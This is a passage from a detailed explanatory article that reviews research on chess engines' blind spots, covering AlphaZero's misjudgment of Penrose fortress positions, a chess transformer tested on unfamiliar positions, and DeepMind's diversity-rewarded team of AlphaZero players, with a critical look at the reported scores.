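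The listed set sizes don't match the scores either. The paper lists 15 Challenge puzzles, but every percentage in that column is a multiple of one seventeenth, which fits a set of 17. Averaging three runs on 15 puzzles doesn't explain this, since it can't give 11.76 percent. The Penrose baseline score fits two correct answers out of 55, while the other scores in its column fit the listed 53.

Both sets may once have had two more positions. That would explain the counts, but it would also mean the ordinary and the retrained AlphaZero were tested on slightly different versions of the Penrose set. A stricter pass mark might explain the low baseline. The paper sometimes requires a value within 0.1 of the true result, though 0.25 is the stated mark for its main results.

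The main finding holds despite these problems. If the true baseline was 41 percent, AlphaZero improved from about 22 correct positions to 51, which is still a large gain. Its exact size is uncertain, so the jump from 3.64 to 96.23 percent needs this caveat whenever it is quoted.

Zahavy and colleagues also don't report how the new training affected AlphaZero's strength in normal games. It might have made AlphaZero weaker in them. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks trained on Oware evaluated late-game positions better but opening positions worse, and played worse overall.

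### Variants it hadn't trained on

Success on the training positions shows that the network can represent the right values, but not that AlphaZero understood why the positions are drawn. Zahavy and colleagues therefore ran two more tests in which they held back some of the Penrose set.

| Positions held back | Training positions | Test positions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random selection | 36 | 17 | 88.24% (15 of 17) |
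| Penrose's 2017 position and all its variants | 36 | 17 | 11.76% (2 of 17) |

The first test was easy because the set contains many nearly identical positions. AlphaZero might train on a position with four bishops and then be tested on the same position with three. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that it generalises well to such variants.

The program that always answers "draw" might also have scored 15 out of 17, since a random selection of 17 positions contains about two wins or losses on average. The paper doesn't identify the two positions AlphaZero got wrong. If they were the ones that weren't draws, AlphaZero may have learned only that anything resembling its training positions is drawn.

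In the second test, "draw" was the right answer for 15 of the 17 positions. AlphaZero got only two of the 17 right, so it misjudged at least 13 of the draws. Nearly all of its training positions had been draws too, but it didn't extend that answer to positions with a new design.

AlphaZero's training positions included the Penrose position with two legal moves, along with its variants. It played many games from the Penrose position but still misjudged the 2017 position, which works the same way with the colours swapped. A person who understood one should find the other easy, so this error is the strongest evidence that AlphaZero had learned patterns rather than the reason for the draw.

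The paper describes this test in two ways. The caption of its results table says that AlphaZero trained on one Penrose position and was tested on the other, but the appendix describes the larger training set used here. The appendix fits the numbers better, since removing 17 positions from 53 leaves 36.

The 17 test positions are all versions of a single design, so in effect the test shows one failure to transfer. Zahavy and colleagues give no score for ordinary AlphaZero on those 17, so the training may have helped a little or not at all. The 36 training positions, from about a dozen designs, are also very few to learn a general principle from. Training on thousands of different fortresses, mixed with false ones that have a way through, might work better.

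### A transformer on unfamiliar boards

Another way to study the problem is to deliberately remove a type of position from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The model learned to predict Stockfish's move in about 528 million positions from Lichess games, rather than learning from self-play, and it plays without search.

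The training data excluded about 2.5 million positions that can only arise after a pawn has promoted. In these, a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on the same colour. This rule would have removed both Penrose positions. The table shows how often the transformer's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice, in percent.

| Positions | Legal | Same as Stockfish |
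| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles of a familiar type | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles of the removed type | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions of a familiar type | 100 | 56.3 |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2 | 2.0 |

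The transformer still followed the rules of movement almost always in the unfamiliar puzzles. It chose only four illegal moves, all with a piece that was shielding its own king from check.

The quality of the transformer's moves is harder to judge from the table, because a move can differ from Stockfish's and still be good. A side with three queens may have many winning moves, and a starting position has many reasonable ones. The puzzles allow a clearer comparison because they usually have only one good move. Unfamiliar pieces made little difference in the puzzles. The transformer found the complete solution to 58.8 percent of those with familiar pieces and 54.7 percent of those with unfamiliar ones.

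Mészáros and colleagues also had the transformer play whole games of Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20, it finished between levels 2 and 3 in normal chess but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. Against opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so Chess960 weakens them too, while Stockfish searches for a move in the same way in both games.

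It did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last in that tournament, although about 95 percent of its moves as White and 97 percent as Black were legal.

These results don't directly explain AlphaZero's errors, because they come from a different kind of training and test moves rather than values. But they show that an unfamiliar position isn't enough to cause an error. Tactics that work with one queen mostly still work with three, so a network can apply what it has learned. In a fortress, what the network has learned about extra material leads to the wrong evaluation. This suggests a narrower hypothesis, that engines go wrong in positions that are rare in training and where the usual patterns don't hold.

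### Can self-play find these positions itself?

Starting games from the puzzles worked because people had already found the weak spots. Several researchers have tried letting the engine choose its own starting positions. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, stores positions from AlphaZero's earlier games or searches and starts many new games from them. They tested it on Connect Four and small-board (9×9) Go.

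Go-Exploit gave more accurate values than ordinary AlphaZero. On positions from normal 9×9 Go games, the average squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the four versions of Go-Exploit. On positions that came up only during search, it was 0.244 for AlphaZero and between 0.165 and 0.179 for Go-Exploit. More varied positions may explain only part of this improvement. Go-Exploit also had about twice as many game results to learn from, because games that start in the middle are shorter.

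It picks its stored positions at random, however, including the many that the engine already judges correctly. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, gave priority to positions that the engine had misjudged. They measured this with a quantity called regret:

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}(V_i - z)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the position after $t$ moves, $T$ marks the end of the game, $V_i$ is the searched value of the move chosen at step $i$, and $z$ is the result. Most positions have a regret close to zero. If an engine shuffled its pieces in a fortress, kept its value at +0.9 and then drew, the regret would be about 0.81. The method would therefore keep returning to that fortress until the values became more accurate.

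Tsai and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Go, Othello and Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. On average, it was 77 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit. By those figures, Go-Exploit was slightly weaker than AlphaZero, although it had clearly beaten AlphaZero in Trudeau and Bowling's 9×9 Go matches. When Tsai and colleagues used the method to continue training an already strong 9×9 Go network, the network's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3 to 78.2 percent, while the other two methods brought no improvement.

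The studies report no chess results for either method, and both methods can only return to positions that the engine's own games or searches have reached. They might help with the blocked positions that sometimes arise in normal play, but the Penrose positions, with their extra bishops, would hardly ever get into the store. To reach more unusual positions without human help, the engine would have to play differently, as DeepMind's diverse team was meant to do.

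## How was a team of different AlphaZero players trained?

DeepMind's diverse team consists of up to ten AlphaZero players that share one network but play differently. Zahavy and colleagues kept the test puzzles out of training, so the players learned only from their own games.

### Why several players might help

Chess is far too large for trial and error to reach perfect play in practice, so training settles on one of many strong ways to play. The result depends on the engine's memory, its computing power and the games it happened to learn from. An AlphaZero that usually opens the centre will seldom encounter locked pawns, so its estimates for those positions may be less accurate. An equally strong player with other habits would have gaps in other kinds of positions.

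Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with a small map of imaginary positions. An engine that always picks the same move follows one path through the map, even where another move is just as good. It leaves that path only if either the engine or its opponent chooses a different good move. The design therefore includes a reward for playing differently and a method for choosing opponents.

The map also contains a position that arises only after a mistake, and neither change leads the players to it. Neither change leads them to the Penrose positions either, because players trying to win hardly ever promote pawns to bishops. More varied ordinary games can help with these positions only if they also improve the network's estimates for positions that none of its players reach.

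Human teams partly inspired the team of AlphaZero players. Garry Kasparov once played a game against thousands of people who voted on each move, and he wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. In Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, the computer scientist Allison Liemhetcharat argues that a larger group is more likely to include a player whose training covers a given puzzle, and expects this to reduce the problem of unfamiliar positions but not remove it.

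A simple way to get different players is to train AlphaZero several times from different random weights. The resulting copies do play differently, for example in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. But training ten copies takes ten times as much computation, and nothing in the training encourages them to play differently.

### One network with a player label

Zahavy and colleagues instead trained a single network and added a player label to its input. The label consists of one extra 8×8 layer for each player. The current player's layer contains only ones and the other layers only zeros. From the position $s$ and the player's number $i$, the network computes three outputs:

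$$(p, v, v_d) = f_\theta(s, i)$$

The policy $p$ and the value $v$ work as in ordinary AlphaZero, except that they can differ between players. The third output, $v_d$, is a second value that estimates how much reward for playing differently the player will collect from this position onward.

All players use the same weights, so training on one player's games also changes the others. Quanta Magazine's statement that the players trained independently is therefore misleading. The researchers also tried a more elaborate label that could adjust the network's internal signals for each player, but found no significant gain.

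### Measuring a player's style

To reward players for being different, the researchers needed to measure how different they were. They described the board after each move as a list $\phi$, which records where each type of piece stands and which castling rights remain. They left out the earlier positions, the side to move and the half-move clock because these add little information about style.

A player's style, $\psi$, is the average of $\phi$ over its games. If the entry for a white king on g1 is 0.6, the king stands there in 60 percent of the positions. The distance between two players is the straight-line distance between their averages.

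Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list had only two entries:

| Entry | Player A | Player B | Difference (A − B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White king on g1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| White pawn on g3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The distance is then $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. Player A castles kingside more often or earlier, and player B advances the g-pawn more often.

This is a crude measure of style because it averages each square separately, so it doesn't record which pieces stood on the board together. Two players could have similar averages even if one regularly locked the pawns and the other never did. The reward therefore encourages unusual piece placement, which may not produce unusual kinds of position.

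### From distance to reward

Let $d$ be a player's distance from its nearest teammate and $l$ the distance the researchers want. Apart from a weight that will come in later, each player contributes this amount to the team's diversity:

$$D = 0.5\,d^2 - 0.2\,\frac{d^5}{l^3}$$

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) introduced this formula for simulated walking figures. The first term repels teammates and the second attracts them, an idea borrowed from atoms in a crystal, which repel each other at close range and attract each other from further away. The formula uses only the nearest teammate because, with an average over all teammates, two identical players could still score well by being far from everyone else.

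The derivative shows where the repulsion ends:

$$\frac{dD}{dd} = d - \frac{d^4}{l^3} = d\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{l}\right)^3\right)$$

It is positive when $d$ is smaller than $l$, zero when they are equal, and negative when $d$ is larger. The coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 serve only to cancel the exponents 2 and 5.

AlphaZero also needs a reward for individual moves, while $D$ depends on an average over whole games. The fastest way for player $i$ to increase its distance from its nearest teammate $j$ is to shift its average in the direction $(\psi^i - \psi^j)/d$. Multiplying this direction by the derivative gives the gradient:

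$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{l}\right)^3\right)(\psi^i - \psi^j)$$

Each position pulls the average $\psi^i$ towards its own list $\phi$. A position therefore helps to the extent that its list points the same way as the gradient, and the diversity reward measures exactly that:

$$r_d = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{l}\right)^3\right)\,\phi \cdot (\psi^i - \psi^j)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The factor in front changes with distance as follows:

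| Distance | Factor | $D$, in units of $l^2$ | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5\,l$ | 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 0.119 | Repels |
| $l$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.300 | None |
| $1.2\,l$ | 1 − 1.728 = −0.728 | 0.222 | Attracts |

In the two-entry example, suppose $l$ is 1, which makes the factor 0.875. Player A's reward is 0.875 × 0.3, or about +0.26, for a position with the king on g1 and no pawn on g3. Its reward is −0.875 × 0.4 = −0.35 for a position with a pawn on g3 and the king elsewhere. The signs are reversed for player B. If the players were 1.2 apart, the factor would be negative, and each would be rewarded for reaching positions typical of the other.

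The reward for a given position therefore changes as the team changes, since a habit is only unusual if the nearest teammate doesn't share it. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) showed that a fixed reward can't express certain goals about how often an agent visits each situation, and developed a general method for pursuing them. The diversity reward uses the same approach, but the theory covers only convex objectives. In the DOMiNO work, Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the objective of pushing players apart isn't convex, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments. In one experiment, a simulated figure learned to stand on both legs, on either leg alone and with its legs spread, while still scoring highly for standing.

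### Mixing style with winning

A player that cared only about being different could simply play badly in an original way. Each player's total reward therefore combines the diversity reward with the game result $r_e$:

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,r_d + \lambda\,r_e$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the same for all players except player 0, for which it is 1. Player 0 gets no diversity reward and trains only to win.

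A player uses the same mixture in its search, passing $\lambda v + (1 - \lambda)v_d$ back up the tree instead of ordinary AlphaZero's value $v$. It also adds the diversity rewards it would collect on the way to the evaluated position. Only the player's own moves count towards these rewards. During training, the network learns $v_d$ from the diversity rewards over the player's next few moves and its own estimate of the rewards after that.

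An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let $\lambda$ be 0.9 and ignore the rewards on the way:

| Move | Value $v$ | Diversity value $v_d$ | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual move | +0.30 | 0 | 0.270 |
| Unusual good move | +0.28 | +0.40 | 0.292 |
| Unusual blunder | −0.50 | +0.40 | −0.410 |

The player slightly prefers the unusual good move and still rejects the blunder. Training eventually makes this preference part of the policy too. But for every player except player 0, the searched value no longer estimates only the result.

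In DOMiNO, the other agents had to reach a fixed share, such as 90 percent, of the score of the agent trained without a diversity reward. Whenever one fell short, an automatic adjustment gave the task more weight. The chess team has a single fixed $\lambda$ and no such minimum. This is risky because when Zahavy and colleagues tried fixed weights with repulsion alone in DOMiNO, small changes in the weight made the agents jump from being diverse but performing poorly to performing well but behaving alike. In the chess team, the attraction term is supposed to prevent this, since the diversity reward vanishes at distance $l$ and leaves the player free to concentrate on winning. Zahavy and colleagues don't report $\lambda$ or $l$, so it's hard to tell how much playing strength they were willing to give up for variety.

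A bad choice of $\lambda$ does not affect player 0's own reward. Player 0 still differs from ordinary AlphaZero because it shares its weights with teammates that play other kinds of games.

### Choosing opponents

A player can also learn something new from facing different opponents. For each training game, a program called the matchmaker picks a player and a colour at random, then picks an opponent. Zahavy and colleagues tried six ways of doing this:

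| Method | Opponents of player $i$ |
| --- | --- |
| Self-play | Itself |
| Uniform | Anyone on the team, with equal probability |
| Fictitious play | Players 0 to $i$, with equal probability |
| PSRO-NASH | Players 0 to $i$, weighted by their results |
| PSRO-RECTIFIED | As in PSRO-NASH, but only those it beats or draws with |
| PSRO-CYCLE | Another player in a cycle; the last player meets a weighted mix of the whole team |

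PSRO-NASH takes its weights from a Nash equilibrium, here a mix of opponents that is as hard as possible to exploit. The matchmaker tracks the results between players and calculates separate weights for White and Black. In the paper's illustration with four players, the last player plays itself in 60 percent of its games, player 2 in 20 percent, and players 0 and 1 in 10 percent each. Player 0 always plays itself, as in ordinary AlphaZero training.

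When two different players meet, the network learns only from the experience of the player for whom the matchmaker picked the opponent. Learning from both sides would largely cancel the intended effect. The players have no information about which opponent they are facing, so each one searches as if the opponent shared its policy and values.

The researchers compared all six methods with and without the diversity reward, and with and without hiding the opponent's identity. No method was clearly better than the rest, and the differences were smallest on the large puzzle collections, where chance affects the results least. They used PSRO for their main experiments but call that choice arbitrary.

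They attribute this to chess being mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. Elaborate matchmaking helps most in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, where a player can look strong until it meets the one style that defeats it. In chess, a strong player is already a good test of almost any style. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison used the quickly trained version of the team, so it could have missed small benefits.

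### The two training setups

Zahavy and colleagues trained the team in a full and a fast version:

| | Full | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 10 | 5 |
| Training steps | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Positions per step | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Positions kept from the games | A random 10% | All |
| Training time | About a week | Less than a day |

In both versions, the players ran 400 simulations per move during training, half as many as AlphaZero in 2017. Training also hid earlier positions from the network with a probability of 0.2, because a puzzle doesn't include the moves that led to it.

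The ordinary AlphaZero used for comparison went through the same training and played as many games as the whole team combined. In the full version of the team, which had ten players, each therefore played only about a tenth as many games. Because the players shared weights, each also benefited from the others' games, which helped make up for its smaller share.

Training the team takes about as much compute as training one AlphaZero. Using it takes more, because every player runs its own search, so a team of ten needs ten searches for each position.

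### Choosing one player's answer

Those searches can produce up to ten different moves. Zahavy and colleagues score the team in two ways. The best-of-team score, which they call "max-over-latents", counts a puzzle as solved if at least one player solves it. It measures what the team can find, but nobody could use it to choose a move, because calculating it requires knowing the solution.

A team selection rule must choose using only the numbers from the searches, without the solution. Its score can at most equal the best-of-team score. To be worth the extra searches, it should beat player 0, usually the strongest player.

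The four rules use each move's visits $n$, its average value $Q$ and its exploration bonus $U$:

- **Visits** picks the player whose favourite move received the most visits.
- **Value** picks the player with the highest $Q$ for any move.
- **Lower confidence bound** picks the player with the highest $Q - U$. Subtracting the bonus, which the search normally adds, penalises moves that the search has hardly examined.
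- **Gap** finds the highest $Q$ on the team, keeps every player whose own best $Q$ is within a set margin of it, and picks the lowest of those.

The last rule looks odd, but there is a reason for it. When several players make uncertain estimates, the highest is often too high, so a slightly lower one may be more trustworthy. In this invented example, each player has a different best move and the margin is 0.05:

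| Player | Visits | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q - U$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 920 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 700 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 450 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 610 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The highest $Q$ is 0.44, so the gap rule keeps players 1, 2 and 3, which each have a $Q$ of at least 0.39. It then picks player 3, which has the lowest value of the three. The visits rule would pick player 0, the value rule player 2, and the lower confidence bound rule player 1.

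For puzzles, the margin is the largest exploration bonus that any player gives to any move. Zahavy and colleagues found that it was usually small, which made the gap rule similar to the value rule. But the selection formula leaves bad moves with large bonuses after a long search, so the margin should be large whenever a position allows a blunder. Perhaps the researchers calculated the margin from the leading moves only.

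The value rule favours players that are too optimistic, which is a weakness in fortresses. If the stronger side is to move in a drawn fortress, and nine players give the position a value of 0 while the tenth gives it +0.9, the rule picks the tenth, which is wrong. The rule does correct for players that are too pessimistic. If the weaker side is to move, and nine players evaluate the position as lost while one evaluates it as drawn, the rule picks the one that is right.

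The researchers also looked for methods that needed less computation. They tried choosing a player by its raw value or its policy before the search, so that only that player would have to search, but this did no better than always using player 0. Letting different players evaluate different positions within one search didn't work well either.

### Do the players really play differently?

The players' average piece placement shows some clear preferences. Players 2 and 4 give up their castling rights earlier than the others, and player 2's king spends more time on g1, where it lands after castling kingside. Player 3 castles later, occasionally on the queenside.

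The players are more alike in how they use their pawns. Most advance the two centre pawns, and Zahavy and colleagues also found that most push their a- and h-pawns more often than their b-, f- and g-pawns. Player 5 is an exception, as it tends to move its g-pawn one square and put a bishop on g2 behind it.

Other differences are slight. For example, Player 3's rooks stay on the board for 62 percent of the game on average, compared with 60 percent for other players. The players earned the diversity reward for placing their pieces differently, so these comparisons show only that the reward changed what it directly measures.

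The choice of opening moves is a more independent test. In eight popular openings, the players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters have played, although some are rare. Zahavy and colleagues then counted the number of different moves the team chose in each of 3,233 opening positions:

| Simulations per move | Different moves per position, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
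| 100,000 | 1.65 |

With one simulation, a player in effect plays the move that its policy rates highest, and the players' policies seldom disagree on that move. Most of the variety appears only when the search also uses the players' value estimates. Even at 400 simulations, the average number of different moves is well below the number of players.

The search breaks ties at random, so a single player could also choose different moves on different runs. The paper doesn't report how often that happens, so it's impossible to say how much of the 2.45 comes from the diversity reward.

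Zahavy and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop at 100,000 simulations. One is that styles vary most at an intermediate level, because beginners make the same mistakes and the best players agree on the best moves. They cite a study of human games that found the most variety at a rating of around 1600. The other is that the AlphaZero players learned to differ specifically at 400 simulations, the number used in the training games for calculating the diversity reward.

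Either explanation would be a problem for hard puzzles, where the players may run up to 100 million simulations and could come to agree. Players that choose different opening moves also may not judge fortresses differently, since two players can disagree about where to castle and still misjudge the same locked position.

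## Did the diverse team solve more of the positions?

The diverse team solved more positions than ordinary AlphaZero in all four of the puzzle sets compared below, but its gain was smallest on the fortresses and locked positions, relative to the number AlphaZero had left unsolved. For about 29 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set, at least one of the team's ten players gave the correct judgment, while AlphaZero judged 24 correctly. The team did much better on puzzles that ask for a move.

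### The scores with full training

In the main test, AlphaZero and every player on the team ran 100 million simulations per position. The team used the gap rule as its selection rule. The best-of-team score counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it. All scores are percentages.

| Set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team selection rule | Best-of-team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
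| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

Zahavy and colleagues averaged the results of three evaluations, so the scores can be fractional. On the Penrose set, player 0 solved an average of 26.7 positions and the selection rule 26.3, a difference of one position in one of the three evaluations. On the Challenge set of 15 puzzles, AlphaZero solved about 4.5, player 0 and the rule 6.3 each, and the whole team 8.

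Repeating the evaluation measures the effect of randomness in the search but not of variation between training runs, since the team and AlphaZero each had only one full run. Two AlphaZeros trained from different random weights would probably also differ by a few positions, so a lead of three to five on the Penrose set is weak evidence. The best-of-team lead on Hard Talkchess, about 36 puzzles out of 200, is harder to explain by chance.

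According to the paper's abstract, the team solves twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero, including the Penrose positions. With full training, the team comes closest to this on the Challenge set, where it solves 8 puzzles and AlphaZero solves 4.5. On the Penrose set, it solves 1.2 times as many as AlphaZero. Both comparisons use the best-of-team score rather than the score from the selection rule.

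Stockfish 15, with 20 minutes per position, judged 30 of the Penrose positions correctly, one more than the ten AlphaZero players managed between them. It also outscored the whole team on Hard Talkchess, with 87.6 percent. A program that always answers "draw" would get 46 of the Penrose positions right, and the AlphaZero that trained on the puzzles got at least 51.

### The players mostly fail on the same fortresses

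Player 0 is usually the strongest player, so a teammate is useful when it solves positions that player 0 can't. The next table, calculated from the scores above, shows how often that happened.

| Set | Player 0 fails | Share of those failures that a teammate solves | Net share that the selection rule recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose | 49.7% | 9% | −1% |
| Challenge | 57.8% | 19% | 0% |
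| Hard Talkchess | 31.6% | 50% | 29% |
| Lichess | 3.9% | 64% | 44% |

Between them, player 0's teammates solved half of the Hard Talkchess puzzles that player 0 got wrong. On the Penrose set, they solved only about two of the 26 positions it got wrong, and all ten players failed on the other 24.

Suppose each of the ten players judged half the positions correctly and their errors were unrelated. All ten would then fail together on about one position in a thousand, since 0.5<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.001, and the team would solve nearly the whole set. The actual results were very different, so the players' errors are closely related.

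This isn't surprising, because the players share one network and differ mainly in where they put their pieces. A player that tends to develop a bishop to g2 has had no more training on positions where a king is walled in by its own rooks than a player that doesn't.

Still, Zahavy and colleagues report that some players solved the Penrose positions without training on them, while AlphaZero and other players did not solve them. They think this supports training the players on different games.

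The players would hardly ever have seen the Penrose positions in their own games, so a player that got one right either generalized from more ordinary positions or was lucky. Luck is plausible because the pass mark is so lenient. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, a value of −0.55 for a drawn position fails and −0.45 passes. If ten players' values are scattered around −0.5, at least one will often pass without recognizing the fortress.

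A better test would follow the same player across variants. If a player evaluated Penrose's 2017 position as near 0 with three, four and seven bishops, then changed its evaluation when a White pawn moved and let Black's king out, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The best-of-team score can't show whether any player did this, because a different player may be right on each variant.

### Why choosing a player didn't help

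The selection rule gained nothing on the Penrose set, mainly because even a perfect rule would have added only 2.3 positions to player 0's score. On the Challenge set, it missed a possible gain of 1.7 puzzles.

One possible explanation is that the rule gives preference to high values, so when the side with the extra pieces is to move, it favours the player that most overestimates the material advantage. This is an inference from the rule's formula, not a finding of the paper.

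The positions in the paper's appendix allow a rough check, because the same preference should help when the weaker side is to move. Counting material in the usual way gives this division of the 46 draws:

| Side to move | Draws | Player that high values favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The side with less material | 27 | The one least impressed by material |
| The side with more material | 18 | The one most impressed by material |
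| Material is equal | 1 | Neither |

The explanation therefore works for at most 18 draws, mostly the blocked positions that DeepMind's team composed and the fortresses from the literature. By the same reasoning, the rule should help in the other 27, which include both original Penrose positions.

The rule may fail there for a different reason. Before searching, the less thoroughly trained AlphaZero rated both Penrose positions as wins for White, the side with far less material. If one of the team's players makes the same mistake and its search doesn't correct it, the rule will choose that player over a teammate that gives the correct value of 0. So preferring high values can fail with either side to move, but material causes the failure only in the 18 draws.

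The Challenge set also suggests that material isn't the full explanation. In its nine drawing puzzles, the side to move is trying to save the game. A player that finds the saving fortress should give a value near 0 while its teammates give a losing value, so the rule should pick that player. Yet the rule did no better than player 0. Perhaps the players that found the right moves didn't evaluate the finished fortress as a draw, as happened with AlphaZero and Leela in several positions, and so gave values no higher than their teammates'.

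The rule works much better on Hard Talkchess and Lichess, where many puzzles give it a useful signal. When one player finds a forced win that the others have missed, its value jumps towards +1, and the rule correctly picks that player.

### Shorter training reverses one result

Zahavy and colleagues also ran the fast version of the training three times with five players, and did three matching runs for AlphaZero. They tested the resulting systems with one million simulations per position.

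On the Challenge set, player 0 now solved fewer puzzles than AlphaZero, at 15.6 percent (about 2.3 puzzles) against 28.9 percent (about 4.3). With full training, player 0 had been ahead by nearly two puzzles.

The paper claims that player 0 does better than AlphaZero, or about as well, on most sets in both versions. The Challenge set is an exception in the short version, which matters because it contains multi-step puzzles that people picked to trick engines. The short version is also based on three training runs instead of one.

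A shared network might need longer training because Player 0 plays only a fifth of the games in the small team and shares its weights with four teammates that play differently. Longer training with larger batches could give the network time to learn how each player plays and then benefit from the variety. This would fit both results, but so would chance, since the players differ by two puzzles in each case.

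### Was it diversity or extra search?

A team of ten uses ten full searches where AlphaZero uses one. Some improvement should follow from that alone. Suppose a single player finds the solution to a puzzle in 20 percent of its searches, depending on random tie-breaks. In ten searches it will find the solution at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A best-of-ten score would therefore be far higher than a single score even if all ten players were identical.

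Zahavy and colleagues tested this on the Lichess puzzles with the short training. They compared a team of different players with player 0 searching the same puzzle repeatedly using different random seeds, with the same number of searches for each. The diverse team did better at every group size and search length they tried, both by the best-of-team score and with a selection rule. Since player 0 was the strongest member of the team, the comparison favored the repeated searches.

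Another experiment supports this. Each player normally keeps its diversity reward during the search, so it still favours unusual moves when solving a puzzle. When the researchers switched the reward off, so that every player searched only for the best result, the team's advantage shrank. The network and the number of searches stayed the same, so the difference must come from which moves the players searched.

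The selection formula suggests why this might work. In the earlier calculation for Plaskett's puzzle, an underrated move's visits grew in proportion to its policy probability but only with the square root of the number of simulations. A search ten times longer therefore gives the move about 3.2 times as many visits. Ten separate searches by the same player each give it the same small number of visits. A teammate whose policy assigns the move ten times the probability gives it ten times as many visits in a single search.

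There is fairly good evidence that diversity helps on Lichess puzzles, but that evidence doesn't extend to the Penrose set, where more visits to a move won't help if the network misjudges all the positions that follow it.

Repeated searches are also a weak baseline. Someone with ten times the computing power would normally run one longer search, which can build on what it has already found, instead of starting again ten times. The strictest test would compare five players with one player that searches five times as long.

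In the full test, though, a single search couldn't grow any further because a bigger search tree wouldn't fit in memory. Ten players can search one after another in the same memory, so a team can still use additional computing time.

Separately trained copies are a different control, because their weights differ and they can disagree more than repeated searches do. Zahavy and colleagues pooled the three short training runs of AlphaZero, did the same for the diverse team, and then applied both the selection rule and the best-of-team score across the runs. This compares independent training with a deliberate reward for variety, but the number of searches isn't equal, since three AlphaZeros need three searches per puzzle and three five-player teams would need fifteen.

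### How the benefit changes with longer searches

In the Lichess experiments, adding players raised the score at every search length. The largest relative gain over player 0 came with 625 simulations, close to the 400 the players used in training. As with the opening moves, the researchers suggest that either variety peaks at medium strength or the players are fitted to the length of their training searches.

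The benefit of diversity could also seem to fade at long searches simply because player 0 leaves few puzzles unsolved, even if the players still differ as much as before. The relative gain compares the number of puzzles the team solves with the number player 0 solves. After full training, player 0 solved 96.1 percent, so even a perfect team could improve on it by only 4 percent.

In these experiments, choosing the player by highest value or by lower confidence bound also worked better than choosing by number of visits. The number of visits measures how strongly a player's search settled on one move. An ordinary move with no serious alternative can receive nearly all of them, while a player that finds a surprising sacrifice late in its search will have used many visits on other moves.

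### Matches against AlphaZero

Zahavy and colleagues also had the fully trained team play complete games against AlphaZero, starting from 74 openings, with 400 simulations per move. They averaged the results over 500 random seeds, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Player | Score against AlphaZero | Elo difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | +30 |
| Player chosen for each opening by the gap rule | 57.18% | +50 |
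| Best player for each opening, with hindsight | 58.6% | +60 |

All ten players beat AlphaZero, by between 21 and 30 Elo. Player 0 was the strongest, but player 2 was only 0.2 Elo behind. This consistency makes the result look more reliable than it is, because the ten players share one network from one training run. If that run happened to turn out well, all ten would benefit. The 500 seeds make the measurement precise for these two trained networks, but they don't measure how another pair would do.

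The extra 20 Elo from choosing players depended on information the team wouldn't have against a real opponent. In the puzzles, the rule for choosing a player uses statistics from the current search. In the matches, the researchers picked a player based on how each had scored against AlphaZero from the same opening in the other 499 games, then counted that player's result in the remaining game.

This is like a human team that has played hundreds of games against one opponent and now chooses who should play each opening. The players' strengths differ consistently enough to predict a new game, but the team might not choose well against an unfamiliar opponent or in an opening it hasn't tried.

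The differences between players seem real. All of them scored about the same in the Winawer line of the French Defence, but player 0 was weak compared with its teammates in the Blumenfeld Gambit and strong in a line of the Benoni. Player 0 had the best average but wasn't the best in any single opening. Player 2 scored highest as White, with 69.9 percent, and player 9 scored highest as Black, with 40.4 percent.

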